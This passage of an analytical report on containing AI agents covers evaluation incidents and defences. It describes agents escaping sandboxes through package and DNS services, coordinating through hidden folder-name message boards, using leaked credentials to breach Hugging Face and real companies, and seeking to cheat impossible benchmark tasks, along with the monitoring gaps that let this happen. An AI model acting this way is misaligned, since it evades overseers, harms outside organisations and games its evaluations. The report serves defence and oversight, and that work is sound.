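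Agents built another board on 8 July by putting messages in folder names. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, covers this board in detail in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, found that posting required only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users from communicating. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another completely, but roughly 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

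The board was a coverage gap. The agents could have cooperated even with every container intact, because their containers allowed the same service and nothing separated the agents within it. METR's message count comes from a copy of the board, so it is more reliable than the findings on what the agents were trying to do, for which the investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

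OpenAI's web cache had a similar weakness. On 26 May, agents with permission to use it found six access tokens that users had accidentally made public. The tokens were for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and the agents used them to create a repository there and run a small program that relayed their web requests. A channel meant for accessing web content had therefore also let agents make changes to someone else's service. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity contributed to the July breach. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI's agents also posted messages to each other on a public wiki.

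In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, researchers deliberately gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 live internet access and disabled its safeguards against hacking. The model then took unauthorised actions on the internet. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the model did not escape its sandbox and that the institute found no real-world harm. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented the actions, because the model used a connection the researchers had allowed.

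### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's containers could not connect to the internet directly, but Artifactory could. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to outside addresses through Artifactory. In late June, they gained administrator rights over the service. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July after an outage, rebuilt it without the known weaknesses and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

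The tests came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known vulnerability into a working attack on software. Some tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that couldn't succeed looked for ways to cheat and inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material.

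Between 10 and 13 July, agents combined leaked user credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR estimates that about 700 agents were involved. It concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions.

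This was a sandbox escape, because OpenAI meant the boundary to keep agents off the internet. But the message board made the escape far more useful. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them there, so agents in later tests could start with those instead of having to find their own. Patching the flaw in Artifactory would have closed that route to the internet but left the board in place. Raftari attributes much of the risk to a single service supplying packages, giving agents something to take over, and storing what earlier runs had learned.

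OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the environment, but other supporting services can also carry traffic. On 20 September, an agent was training on a search task with access only to a stored copy of the web. It tried to contact a public chatbot, but the web proxy blocked the request. The environment also had a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address for a name such as example.com. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the resolver could reach the public internet, and that the agent used it to send questions to the chatbot and got an answer. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

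### Boundaries that nobody had tested

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs for anything similar and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups the six runs into three incidents, all in an environment run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

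In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Across four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. In the last incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

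No model had to defeat the sandbox in any of these runs. The open connection was a misconfiguration by the definitions used so far, and the prompt made it worse by giving the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right for the open connection, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the system was real but carried on. The environment had no control that would have stopped a model from doing so.

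Much less information is public about Google's Gemini, with only press reports and statements by Google and Irregular, and no technical report. In May, Gemini also had unintended internet access during an Irregular exercise, and it entered the systems of three real companies. One had the same name as the fictional target, and Gemini guessed a password to get in, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. It entered the other two with credentials it had found in public repositories.

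TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases and did no harm. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google also said it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. It is hard to call this containment, since Gemini stopped only after it had logged in to other people's systems.

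Irregular told reporters that the same problem had affected other AI companies. Each company had relied on Irregular's environment, so one mistaken belief about a network exposed outsiders to several companies' models. Prompts, contracts and network diagrams record what people believe about a boundary, so somebody has to test the boundary by trying to cross it from inside. Singh and colleagues demand a record that a control was active during the run, which would have required such a test here.

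### Testing for open routes

Trying to load a public web page from inside Irregular's environment would probably have revealed the open connection within seconds. Anthropic lists validating every internet path before testing as one measure that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

OpenAI's sandboxes would have passed the same simple test. On 9 July, its network controls refused an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and on 20 September the web proxy did the same. Both agents then reached the internet through a supporting service. A useful test therefore has to check every service an agent can reach, including the package repository and the DNS resolver, for ways to make it forward traffic.

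Testing also has to continue while the agents work. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory, then a successful one about 35 hours later. A check on 6 July would have passed, even though the service already contained the flaw. OpenAI is now adding automated probes and using its own models to search for new routes. A failed probe doesn't prove that no route exists, because the next agent may be more capable or have more time.

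Connectivity tests also have nothing to offer when the route is supposed to be open, as with the billing library.

### Limiting credentials to one task

In the billing example, a credential that allowed only downloads would have blocked the upload during the debugging task. When the developer asked for a release, the harness could have obtained a different credential that permitted one upload and then expired. This is probably the easiest way to fit a boundary to a task's purpose, because the registry enforces the limit and nobody has to interpret written instructions. Each credential also belongs to one run, which makes it easier to trace actions to the run that took them.

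Somebody has to decide which permissions a task needs, and the smallest useful set may still allow misuse. OpenAI removed the shared Artifactory credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but two days later agents built the folder-name board, which needed only the ability to install packages.

Limiting the credentials an organisation issues also doesn't stop an agent from using others it finds. OpenAI's agents used leaked Hugging Face tokens, and Gemini used other companies' published credentials and a guessed password. Raftari recommends denying unapproved credentials and verifying the target's identity before any login. A proxy could enforce this by refusing any login with a credential the organisation hadn't issued, but it would have to decrypt the traffic and recognise each of the many forms a login can take.

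### Checking the scope of each action

Raftari also proposes that organisations write a task's scope in a form that software can enforce. For a hacking exercise, this could be a list of the machines an agent may attack, and a gate outside the model would check each action against it. The list would have to identify machines by address or another identifier unique to the intended target. A list of company names would have failed in Irregular's exercises, because a fictional company had the same name as a real one.

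Such a list suits a security test with known, purpose-built targets better than it suits open-ended office work. A developer who asks an agent to find out why a program crashes can't list in advance every file and service the agent may need. If she lists too few, the agent will keep asking for exceptions, and she may start approving them without reading them. Raftari offers the framework as a set of hypotheses for others to test, so there is no evidence yet on how often a scope check would stop harmful actions or block legitimate ones.

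A second model can instead judge from the conversation whether an action is in scope. Codex has a mode in which another model reviews tool calls, but only those that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the July incident, possibly enough to stop those runs early. But an agent doesn't need elevated permissions to create a folder in a package service, so that call would not be reviewed. The billing upload would also go unreviewed if the harness already allowed uploads.

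### Monitoring across runs

In the record of a single run, a request that creates an oddly named folder looks like a harmless mistake. Comparing records from hundreds of runs with the package service's own log would show agents reading each other's folders and replying. A monitor that examines one run at a time can easily miss this, even if it examines every action.

OpenAI had already found in a different case that checking actions one at a time was not enough. After a model took steps to get around a security scanner, OpenAI moved to monitoring the direction of a whole session, according to IT Brief UK. That covers more than a single action, but the agents on the message board were in separate sessions. Since July, OpenAI has been extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, aiming to cover all work in which a model has tools. OpenAI claims that its current system would have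 alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it when it already knew the signs in this case.

Better detection helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, for example, an alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach until 20 July.

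Its monitoring was much faster on 20 September. An alert arrived within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. But the automatic stop failed, and engineers ended the run by hand two and a half hours later.

### From laboratory tests to ordinary deployment

The Artifactory message boards, the Hugging Face breach, the September chatbot incident and the Irregular exercises all happened in tests or training, often with safeguards removed. In the security exercises, models were instructed to break into computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block such work, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI also gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models'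 tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions that customers get.

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but that rate is for models given hacking tasks and doesn't apply to agents doing other work. The review also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on AI agents, cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Google's confirmation of its own case in September makes a pattern among AI laboratories more likely. It is little evidence about other companies, because Google's case came from the same evaluator's environment as Anthropic's.

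The same routes can exist in an ordinary company, because they depend on how people build networks. The company may have a package service that all its agents share, a DNS resolver that reaches the internet, and a contractor's environment that nobody has tested from inside. Some of the trouble also started with tasks other than hacking. The May notes in Artifactory began with a missing data file, and an agent had probed the service a few days earlier because it couldn't open the links in a spreadsheet task. The September agent was looking for a blog post's author. These agents were in training and lacked the safeguards of a finished product, but agents in any office will encounter missing files and blocked links.

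Ordinary deployment is also riskier in one respect than Anthropic's exercises, which ran on machines with no access to the company's sensitive systems or customer data. The models in those exercises had to reach the internet before they could harm anyone. A billing agent starts with customer data and working credentials, so one improper request through an allowed connection may be enough to cause harm.

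## Agents started outside the sandbox on developer machines

The developer with the billing program can use a single OpenShell command, given in NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026), to create a sandbox and launch Claude Code inside it. She can also type `claude` in an ordinary terminal, as she did before the company installed OpenShell. The agent will look the same to her, but it will run outside OpenShell.

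A sandbox limits only the processes started within it, so an agent launched from an ordinary terminal has all the developer's permissions. Superconductor's *Why coding agents belong in remote sandboxes* lists what such an agent can access on a work laptop: SSH keys for logging in to servers, cloud credentials, package tokens, browser sessions and routes into the company's internal network. Superconductor has an interest in remote workspaces, but the list is accurate for many developers' machines.

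Each time a developer starts an agent, she chooses whether to run it in the sandbox. The six-month update to Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) reports that at the security company's customers with more than 100 Claude Code users, developers launch the program 6.45 times a day per machine, or about 32 times in a working week. A shortcut could make `claude` start the sandboxed version, but a script or editor that calls the original program directly would bypass the shortcut.

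### Local and shared agents

Octopus Deploy, which makes tools for releasing software, distinguishes local agents from shared ones. A person sets up a local agent in their own workspace, with their own mix of MCP servers and credentials, and uses it for almost anything. A shared agent does a specialised job for many people, such as answering staff questions about invoices, and often runs as a web application.

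The user of a local agent decides at each launch whether to run it in a sandbox. Users of a shared agent can't launch it outside its container, because operators deploy it from a configuration that colleagues can review, and users only send it requests.

Octopus Deploy argues that the word "sandbox" means little for shared agents, because most of their tools are fixed web services that a company can protect with ordinary logins, permissions and firewalls. It makes an exception for tools that run model-written scripts. That exception matters because the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face ran centrally but had a shell. Central hosting makes it easier to put every agent in a sandbox, but an agent that runs its own code still needs one.

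### Why developers run agents without a sandbox

Many developers run agents without a sandbox because the product doesn't turn one on for them. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, while those in Codex, Cursor and Zed are on. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, also reports that Hermes can send commands to Docker or remote systems but applies no operating-system limits to commands it runs locally.

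Platform support is also uneven. In Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Haugland (2026) explains that Cursor's sandbox needs WSL2 on Windows because most of Windows's own sandboxing mechanisms suit browsers and don't support general developer tools. OpenShell needs Docker Desktop on macOS (NVIDIA, *What agent sandbox tools run entirely on your local machine?*, 2026). NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent's built-in sandbox may "fall back silently" in a container that lacks what it needs, so the developer may believe she has protection she doesn't have.

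Developers can avoid the inconveniences of a sandbox by starting the agent in their usual terminal. Some tools stop working inside a sandbox. In May 2026, users on Cursor's forum reported broken DNS lookups, failing file searches, and a sandbox that would not start with one version of the zsh shell on macOS. These are individual complaints, and Cursor may have fixed the problems since. For *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed coding-agent users before building a sandbox for macOS. Respondents found it cumbersome to share files between the laptop and the sandbox, and common complaints included difficult installation and having to set up their shell, tools and logins again.

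Developers tired of approval prompts have a reason to use a sandbox, since a sandboxed agent needs to ask less often, but turning off the prompts is quicker than setting one up. Docker's *YOLO Mode* lists options for turning off prompts in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Cursor. The programmer Simon Willison says Claude Code without prompts "feels like a completely different product", because he can leave it to work on a hard problem while he does something else.

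The permission prompts that these users give up were probably not protecting them very well. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, where one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers may be more careful in real projects, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose. Still, the decline within a session fits what developers report about themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of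 the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% reported becoming less careful over time.

Turning off approval prompts doesn't always turn off the sandbox. Codex has one option that reduces approvals and another that drops both approvals and the sandbox. In Claude Code, a developer who turns off the prompts without enabling a sandbox has neither prompts nor a sandbox. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) therefore recommends bypass mode, which turns off the prompts, only for isolated, disposable containers or virtual machines. A project's settings file can't turn on bypass mode, so a developer who downloads a hostile repository doesn't lose her prompts that way.

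If a company distributes its agent settings through its account with the provider, they don't reach an employee who logs in with a personal account, though settings installed on the laptop would still apply. In its original 2026 report, Cyberhaven found that 58.2% of Claude use and 32.3% of ChatGPT use at its customers went through personal accounts. It collected these figures with a browser extension, so they cover use of the websites, and the rate for agents in a terminal could be very different.

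General-purpose assistants have spread the problem beyond developers. OpenClaw runs on a person's own computer, and Okta's *Phishing the agent* says people use it to manage their inboxes, sort sales leads and buy things. It can read and write files and, if the user allows it, run commands. A coding agent can do much of its work in one project folder, but an assistant that manages someone's email and files needs access to them. Sandboxing is still possible, and Octopus Deploy describes a Microsoft demonstration in which OpenClaw ran in a Windows container with separate settings for files, the clipboard and the internet. But the user or the IT department has to choose those settings, and every useful permission makes the sandbox less restrictive.

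### How common unsandboxed agents are

No independent study has used a representative sample to measure how many developers run agents without a sandbox. Five sources from 2026 provide partial evidence. For one of them, the security company UpGuard (2026) collected Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories.

| Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prasakis, October | 68 coding-agent users in an informal online survey | Fewer than 40% run their agents in a sandbox |
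| Haugland, February | Requests to Cursor on supported platforms, number not published | A third run with the sandbox |
| Anthropic, August | Claude Code usage data, number not published | 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode |
| Salerno and colleagues, October | 107 practitioners | 20.6% approve requests by default |
| UpGuard, January | 18,470 settings files | 22.2% allow file deletion without a prompt |

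Only Prasakis asked users whether they run a sandbox, and at most 27 of his 68 respondents said they do. He recruited them through his professional contacts, a Zurich startup community and Georgia Tech course groups, and he calls the results anecdotal. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Some respondents may not have counted the sandbox built into their agent. The survey makes it plausible that most users lack a sandbox, but the true share could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

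Haugland's figure comes from a much larger product, but it counts requests rather than people and dates from soon after a three-month rollout. Some of the other two-thirds of requests may have involved no terminal commands, so there was nothing to sandbox.

The share of sessions run without a sandbox could be higher or lower than Anthropic's 25%. Some of the sessions in that 25% probably ran in containers, where bypass mode is appropriate. Many of the other 75% probably had no sandbox, because the shell sandbox is off by default. The figure also predates August, when Anthropic began replacing prompts with an automatic check for many users.

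UpGuard's files show that permissions can become very broad even when people keep the prompts on. Claude Code offers to remember a repeated approval, and the rule it saves can be much broader than the command the user approved. In 14.5% of the files, the user had allowed any Python script to run, which gives the agent a way around most of the other rules. Only 1.1% of the files contained any rule that denied an action. More recent usage data from Anthropic shows that, as of June, about half of active users of the terminal version had created a rule that allowed some shell commands to run without a prompt.

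UpGuard's sample is biased because developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories. Those who published theirs may be less careful than average, or may only have been working on hobby projects. One developer can also publish several files. UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), presents a share of files as a share of developers, and permission for particular risky commands as unrestricted access. The data don't justify either change, and they don't show whether the agent ran inside a container.

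Cyberhaven has the best available figures on how many developers use these tools on their own machines. In its original report, which covers 222 companies, the share of developers using coding assistants grew from about 20% at the start of 2025 to 49.5% in December. Cyberhaven has since described these assistants as desktop-based. In the update, the share was 60.5% in May 2026 and 55.5% in June, and Cyberhaven doesn't explain the fall. Cyberhaven sells software that monitors this activity, and its customers may not resemble other companies. The category also includes GitHub Copilot, which some developers use only to complete lines of code.

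Cyberhaven elsewhere reports that adoption of coding assistants grew 357% in a year, or about 4.6-fold, while the shares in the original report imply growth of about 2.5-fold during 2025. The larger figure appears to count users in Cyberhaven's data, so it could rise if customers hired more developers or Cyberhaven gained customers. The two figures may also cover different twelve-month periods. The share is more useful for estimating how many developers could be running an agent outside a sandbox, though neither figure measures how many do.

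### Whether a sandbox saves developers work

A sandbox lets the harness run most commands without interrupting the developer, because the kernel limits the damage they can do. Without one, the harness has to ask before running any command that might do damage. Cursor says it built a sandbox instead of adding more detailed lists of allowed commands to avoid these interruptions.

Haugland reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, but doesn't give the number of sessions or say whether Cursor assigned users to the two groups at random. If users turned off the sandbox for difficult projects, part of the difference would come from the projects. A reduction is still believable, because Cursor designed the sandbox to remove prompts.

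The 40% saving also depends on what a developer did before, because only those who used to approve each command get fewer interruptions. Developers who had already turned off the prompts run the greatest risk, but the saving is no reason for them to switch, since they would see no fewer prompts and would have to deal with blocked connections and broken tools.

In Cursor's tests, agents kept retrying commands that the sandbox had blocked. The company changed the harness to show agents which restriction caused a failure and sometimes recommend requesting more permissions. Agents then recovered much better, but these recommendations can lead them to ask to leave the sandbox, and a person has to judge each request.

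People may judge such requests less carefully because they have a sandbox. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees said they paid less attention in such environments. Less care is reasonable for a command that stays inside the sandbox, but in a product like Cursor, most of the remaining prompts are requests to go outside, where the sandbox no longer limits the damage.

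Claude Code's new auto mode reduces permission prompts, as sandboxes do, so developers who use it have less reason to set up a sandbox. In auto mode, a second model reviews tool calls and blocks those it judges dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment, far more than the testers did. Anthropic designed both the test and the product, but the difference is large enough that auto mode probably does do better than tired people. However, it puts no boundary around the agent, so an approved test run can read every file the developer can.

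### Ways to make sandboxing compulsory

If convenience doesn't persuade every developer to use the sandbox, a company can try to prevent agents from running outside it. The company has four main ways to do this, and no published study compares how well they work against coding agents.

**Centrally managed settings** take the least effort. An administrator sets a policy for every copy of a product, and in Claude Code that policy can make the program exit if its sandbox can't start. Anthropic reports that the company Garner Health used managed settings to set the permission mode to auto mode for all 550 employees. This example shows that a setting can be distributed centrally, but it doesn't show compulsory sandboxing. The drawback for developers is that a tool that fails in the sandbox stays broken until an administrator grants an exception.

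Each product needs its own settings, and some have no sandbox that a company could require. In November 2025, 32% of developers in Cyberhaven's data used two or more coding assistants. A strict policy for Claude Code doesn't restrict Hermes or OpenClaw on the same developer's machine, and it may encourage her to use them if it makes Claude Code awkward to use.

**Controlling which programs may run** on developer machines can cover several agent products at once. If the company's approved agents run in virtual machines, it can block agent programs from running directly on the laptop, because no one needs them there. The rule is harder to write when the sandbox consists of operating-system limits, because the same program runs on the laptop with or without them. The rule would have to check which program started the agent.

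Even a strict list of approved programs misses agents that run inside an approved program. Many agents are scripts for Python or Node.js, which developers need for other work, and some are extensions in an approved editor. Such lists also interrupt developers more than other staff, because developers build new programs all day that nobody could have approved in advance. Blocking by behavior instead of by name is difficult too. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined alerts from Windows computers and found that some of what coding agents do is indistinguishable from normal activity or from an attack.

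**A separate user account for the agent** keeps it from reading the developer's private files or using her saved logins unless someone shares them. This relies on file permissions that every major operating system already has. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* quotes Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber, who recommends giving each agent its own account with only the access it needs. If the agent also gets its own accounts on company servers, their logs can record its work separately from the developer's.

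A separate account for the agent helps only when the developer uses it. She can still start the agent under her own account, so one of the other controls has to enforce the separation. She also has to manage file permissions between the two accounts and maintain a second set of tools and logins. In *Sandboxing local AI Agents*, Casperson combines a restricted account with a virtual machine that can see only the developer's code folder. He also forwards a connection to an MCP server in the developer's code editor, because the agent works better with it. This connection lets the agent reach a program outside the virtual machine, and that program may have permissions that the restricted account lacks.

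**Remote workspaces** move the project and the agent to a server, where the company or a provider starts every session in a sandbox. The company also has to remove the code and credentials from developers' laptops and restrict production systems to connections from the workspaces. Otherwise, a developer can start another agent on her laptop with the same access. With these restrictions, an agent she starts locally can damage much less, whichever product it is and however she launched it. It can still use her email and browser sessions, and anything she copies back to the laptop.

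That makes remote workspaces the strongest of the four for company code, but they probably inconvenience developers the most. Haldar, in *The tension between local and cloud agents*, likes that a local agent can look through his downloads, settings and other projects, including changes he hasn't uploaded. He compares working in the cloud to living in a new hotel room each time. Docker says its cloud sandboxes lack some features of its local ones, including connections to ports on the developer's machine, skills stored there, and full management of local MCP servers.

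If an employee copies a company credential to her home computer and starts an agent there, the managed settings and program lists on her work laptop have no effect. The company could refuse connections from devices it doesn't manage, but some outside services will accept the credential from anywhere.

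## Finding unmanaged agents across an organisation

Discovery means finding the agents that run with an organisation's data or credentials, including any missing from its inventory. At the hypothetical company, 40 of the 400 agents are missing from the inventory.

A company can collect a list of installed programs from each laptop it manages, but the list leaves out many agents. An agent may be a forty-line Python script with no installer, a browser extension, a new feature in an editor the company approved years ago, or a setting in a purchased service. CrowdStrike, a security company, describes suppliers adding agents to online services through routine updates, so that a customer has approved the service but not the agent.

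*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compares the traces left on one Windows workstation by Claude Code and by a short Python script that imitated an agent. It sorts the evidence into six kinds: the program's identity, its running processes, its connections, installation records, configuration and history. Claude Code left all six. The script left only two, a connection to Anthropic's servers and the shell it ran, and both disappear when the script stops.

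People also have to agree on what counts as one agent. Microsoft Defender, a security product, counts each combination of user, device and agent type once. Claude Code running in 15 project folders on one laptop is therefore one agent in Defender, but would be 15 if a company counted by folder.

### Programs and files on endpoints

An endpoint scan checks each laptop or server for running agents and the files they leave behind. Most scans work from a catalogue of known products. In June 2026, Microsoft's catalogue for Defender had 23 entries, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw. The scanning feature was still in preview and required one of Defender's higher licences, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026).

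Catalogue-based detection works well for known products. Canale and Soulis wrote an open-source detector with a catalogue of 39 products, and on the test workstation it matched a separate script for all nine tools they checked. Most errors come from leftover files and background programs. An earlier version reported traces of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, which wasn't installed, because Copilot's editor version had started using the same folder. The detector also listed Claude Desktop and Codex services as active, although these run whether or not anyone uses the application.

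A home-made script isn't in any catalogue, so a scan has to recognise it by what it does. One could flag every program that keeps an encrypted connection open and runs shell commands. Canale and Soulis give a short argument for why this can't work well. Let β(*p*) be the behaviour of a program *p*, meaning the processes it starts and the pattern of its connections, and let ι(*p*) be the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Suppose script *a* connects to a model, and script *b* is the same script connected to a public package index. Then

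β(*a*) = β(*b*), but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*)

If an agent and a harmless script have the same observed behaviour, a detector that uses only that behaviour must give the same result for both, so it either misses the agent or flags the script. Finer details, such as the timing of a model's replies, might still distinguish them, but Canale and Soulis leave that question open.

The test used 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads. A rule based on connections and shells flagged 9 of the agents and 4 of the harmless workloads, including an ordinary package installation. The paper's own detector, which also checks whether the connection goes to a known model service, found all 12 agents in at least three of five runs and flagged no harmless workloads. According to the paper, this result overstates the detector's performance, because the researchers had corrected it after seeing earlier results on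 the same test, and each scan ran seconds after the agent started.

Whether an hourly scan finds an agent depends heavily on when the agent runs. In another experiment, an agent that connected only now and then appeared in 15 of 40 scans run at random times. A script that runs for five minutes has about a 1 in 12 chance of overlapping with an hourly scan. If it runs once a day at a random time, it has about an 82% chance of being caught at least once in 20 days. If it always starts at ten past the hour and the scan runs on the hour, the scan will never catch it. Recording new processes and connections continuously would solve this but produce far more data.

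Sandboxes can also hide agents from discovery. The detector missed an agent inside WSL2 because the agent's processes ran in a virtual machine and did not appear in the laptop's process list. Canale and Soulis expect the same for other virtual machines and for containers. If a developer moves her agent into a container, as a careful company would want, the agent may therefore drop out of the company's inventory. In *How to Discover Shadow AI Agents in Your Enterprise*, an article sponsored by the discovery vendor TraceForce, kenhuangus writes that TraceForce installs a scanner inside each development container as it starts.

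### Network traffic to model providers

A company's proxy logs show which devices connect to OpenAI, Anthropic and other model providers. They can reveal a home-made script as easily as a well-known product, and they cover devices without an endpoint scanner, as long as those devices use the company's network.

Chat programs and translation tools connect to the same model providers' servers as agents do. If an approved application and an unapproved script use the same provider, the network log alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Models that run on the laptop itself produce no outside traffic. Other agents reach their model through a reseller or relay whose name the company doesn't recognise.

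Many providers also share network addresses with unrelated websites. Canale and Soulis tried to identify connections to these providers from each laptop's DNS cache, its temporary list of recently looked-up names, but the entries expired within five minutes, while a connection can stay open for hours. Anthropic publishes addresses reserved for its own service, so connections to it remain recognisable.

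Microsoft's network product, Global Secure Access, can trace traffic to a user, device and process. To cover agents on laptops, it requires TLS inspection, which decrypts the traffic, and a client program on each device, so it also misses laptops without the client. The product labels an agent "shadow" if nobody has registered it in Microsoft's identity system. One of Microsoft's examples is Ollama, which runs models locally and isn't an agent by itself.

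### Access grants and keys

An agent that reads a mailbox or a customer database needs permission from the service that holds it. Many services use OAuth, a standard in which the user approves access on a consent screen and the service gives the application a token to act for the user. Reviewing these grants can find agents that never run on a laptop. Okta collects grants through a plugin in browsers the organisation manages, so the plugin misses grants made in other browsers, though the service normally has a record of them.

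A tool that copies appointments between calendars uses the same kind of grant as an agent, so somebody has to look up what each application does. Grants also tend to remain in place after they are no longer used, so some of the agents a review finds may have stopped running long ago.

A review can't find an agent that works through an employee's open browser session or password, since the service treats the agent as her. This difficulty is common. The main result of a Cloud Security Alliance study is the title of its press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). The company can also list the keys it has bought from model providers, but ten scripts may share one key, and the list won't include an employee's personal key.

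### Administrators' records in online services

Services for building agents keep their own records, which are usually the most detailed. Microsoft's include each agent's model, tools, MCP servers and publication status. With the right licences and settings, Defender finds every custom agent in a company's account on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building service. It can also find agents built on Amazon's and Google's platforms.

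A service's records of its agents include tutorials, drafts and agents that nobody has used since they were created. These records cover only that service, and an agent that an employee builds under a personal account doesn't appear in the company's account. Agent features inside a purchased service may appear only as a setting that an administrator has to know to look for.

### Code repositories

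A search of the company's code can find programs that call a model, files that declare MCP servers, and scheduled jobs that start agents. It can find an agent before its first run and show which tools the agent will have. It can also find MCP settings that some endpoint scans miss. Canale and Soulis's detector, for example, reads the settings in a user's profile but not those in a project folder, and developers often store the project settings in the repository.

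Canale and Soulis cite GitHub's count of more than 1.1 million public repositories that use a software kit for language models. Many of these must be abandoned experiments or simple programs, such as one that asks a model to summarise customer reviews. Such a program shares much of its code with an agent but takes no actions. The count also leaves out scripts that nobody has uploaded and agents that someone assembled on a web page.

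### Estimating how many agents are missing

An organisation can use two incomplete lists of agents to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose an endpoint scan of the hypothetical company finds 300 agents, a review of access grants finds 240, and 180 appear in both. The company has found 300 + 240 − 180 = 360 different agents.

Of the 240 agents in the grant review, the scan found 180, or 75%. If the scan also found 75% of all agents, then its 300 agents are 75% of the total:

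estimated total = 300 × 240 / 180 = 400

About 40 agents are therefore missing from both lists. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Chance alone would move this estimate by only about 18 agents either way. A more serious problem is the assumption that being on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to be on the other. Well-known products are easy to find by both methods, because they are in the scanners' catalogues and connect to services through standard grants. A home-made script with a borrowed password is hard to find by either. The overlap then consists mostly of easy agents, and the scan's success with them makes it look better than it is. The following invented company produces exactly the same lists but has 550 agents:

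| Kind of agent | True number | In endpoint scan | In grant review | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known products | 250 | 210 | 200 | 168 |
| Home-made scripts | 300 | 90 | 40 | 12 |
| All | 550 | 300 | 240 | 180 |

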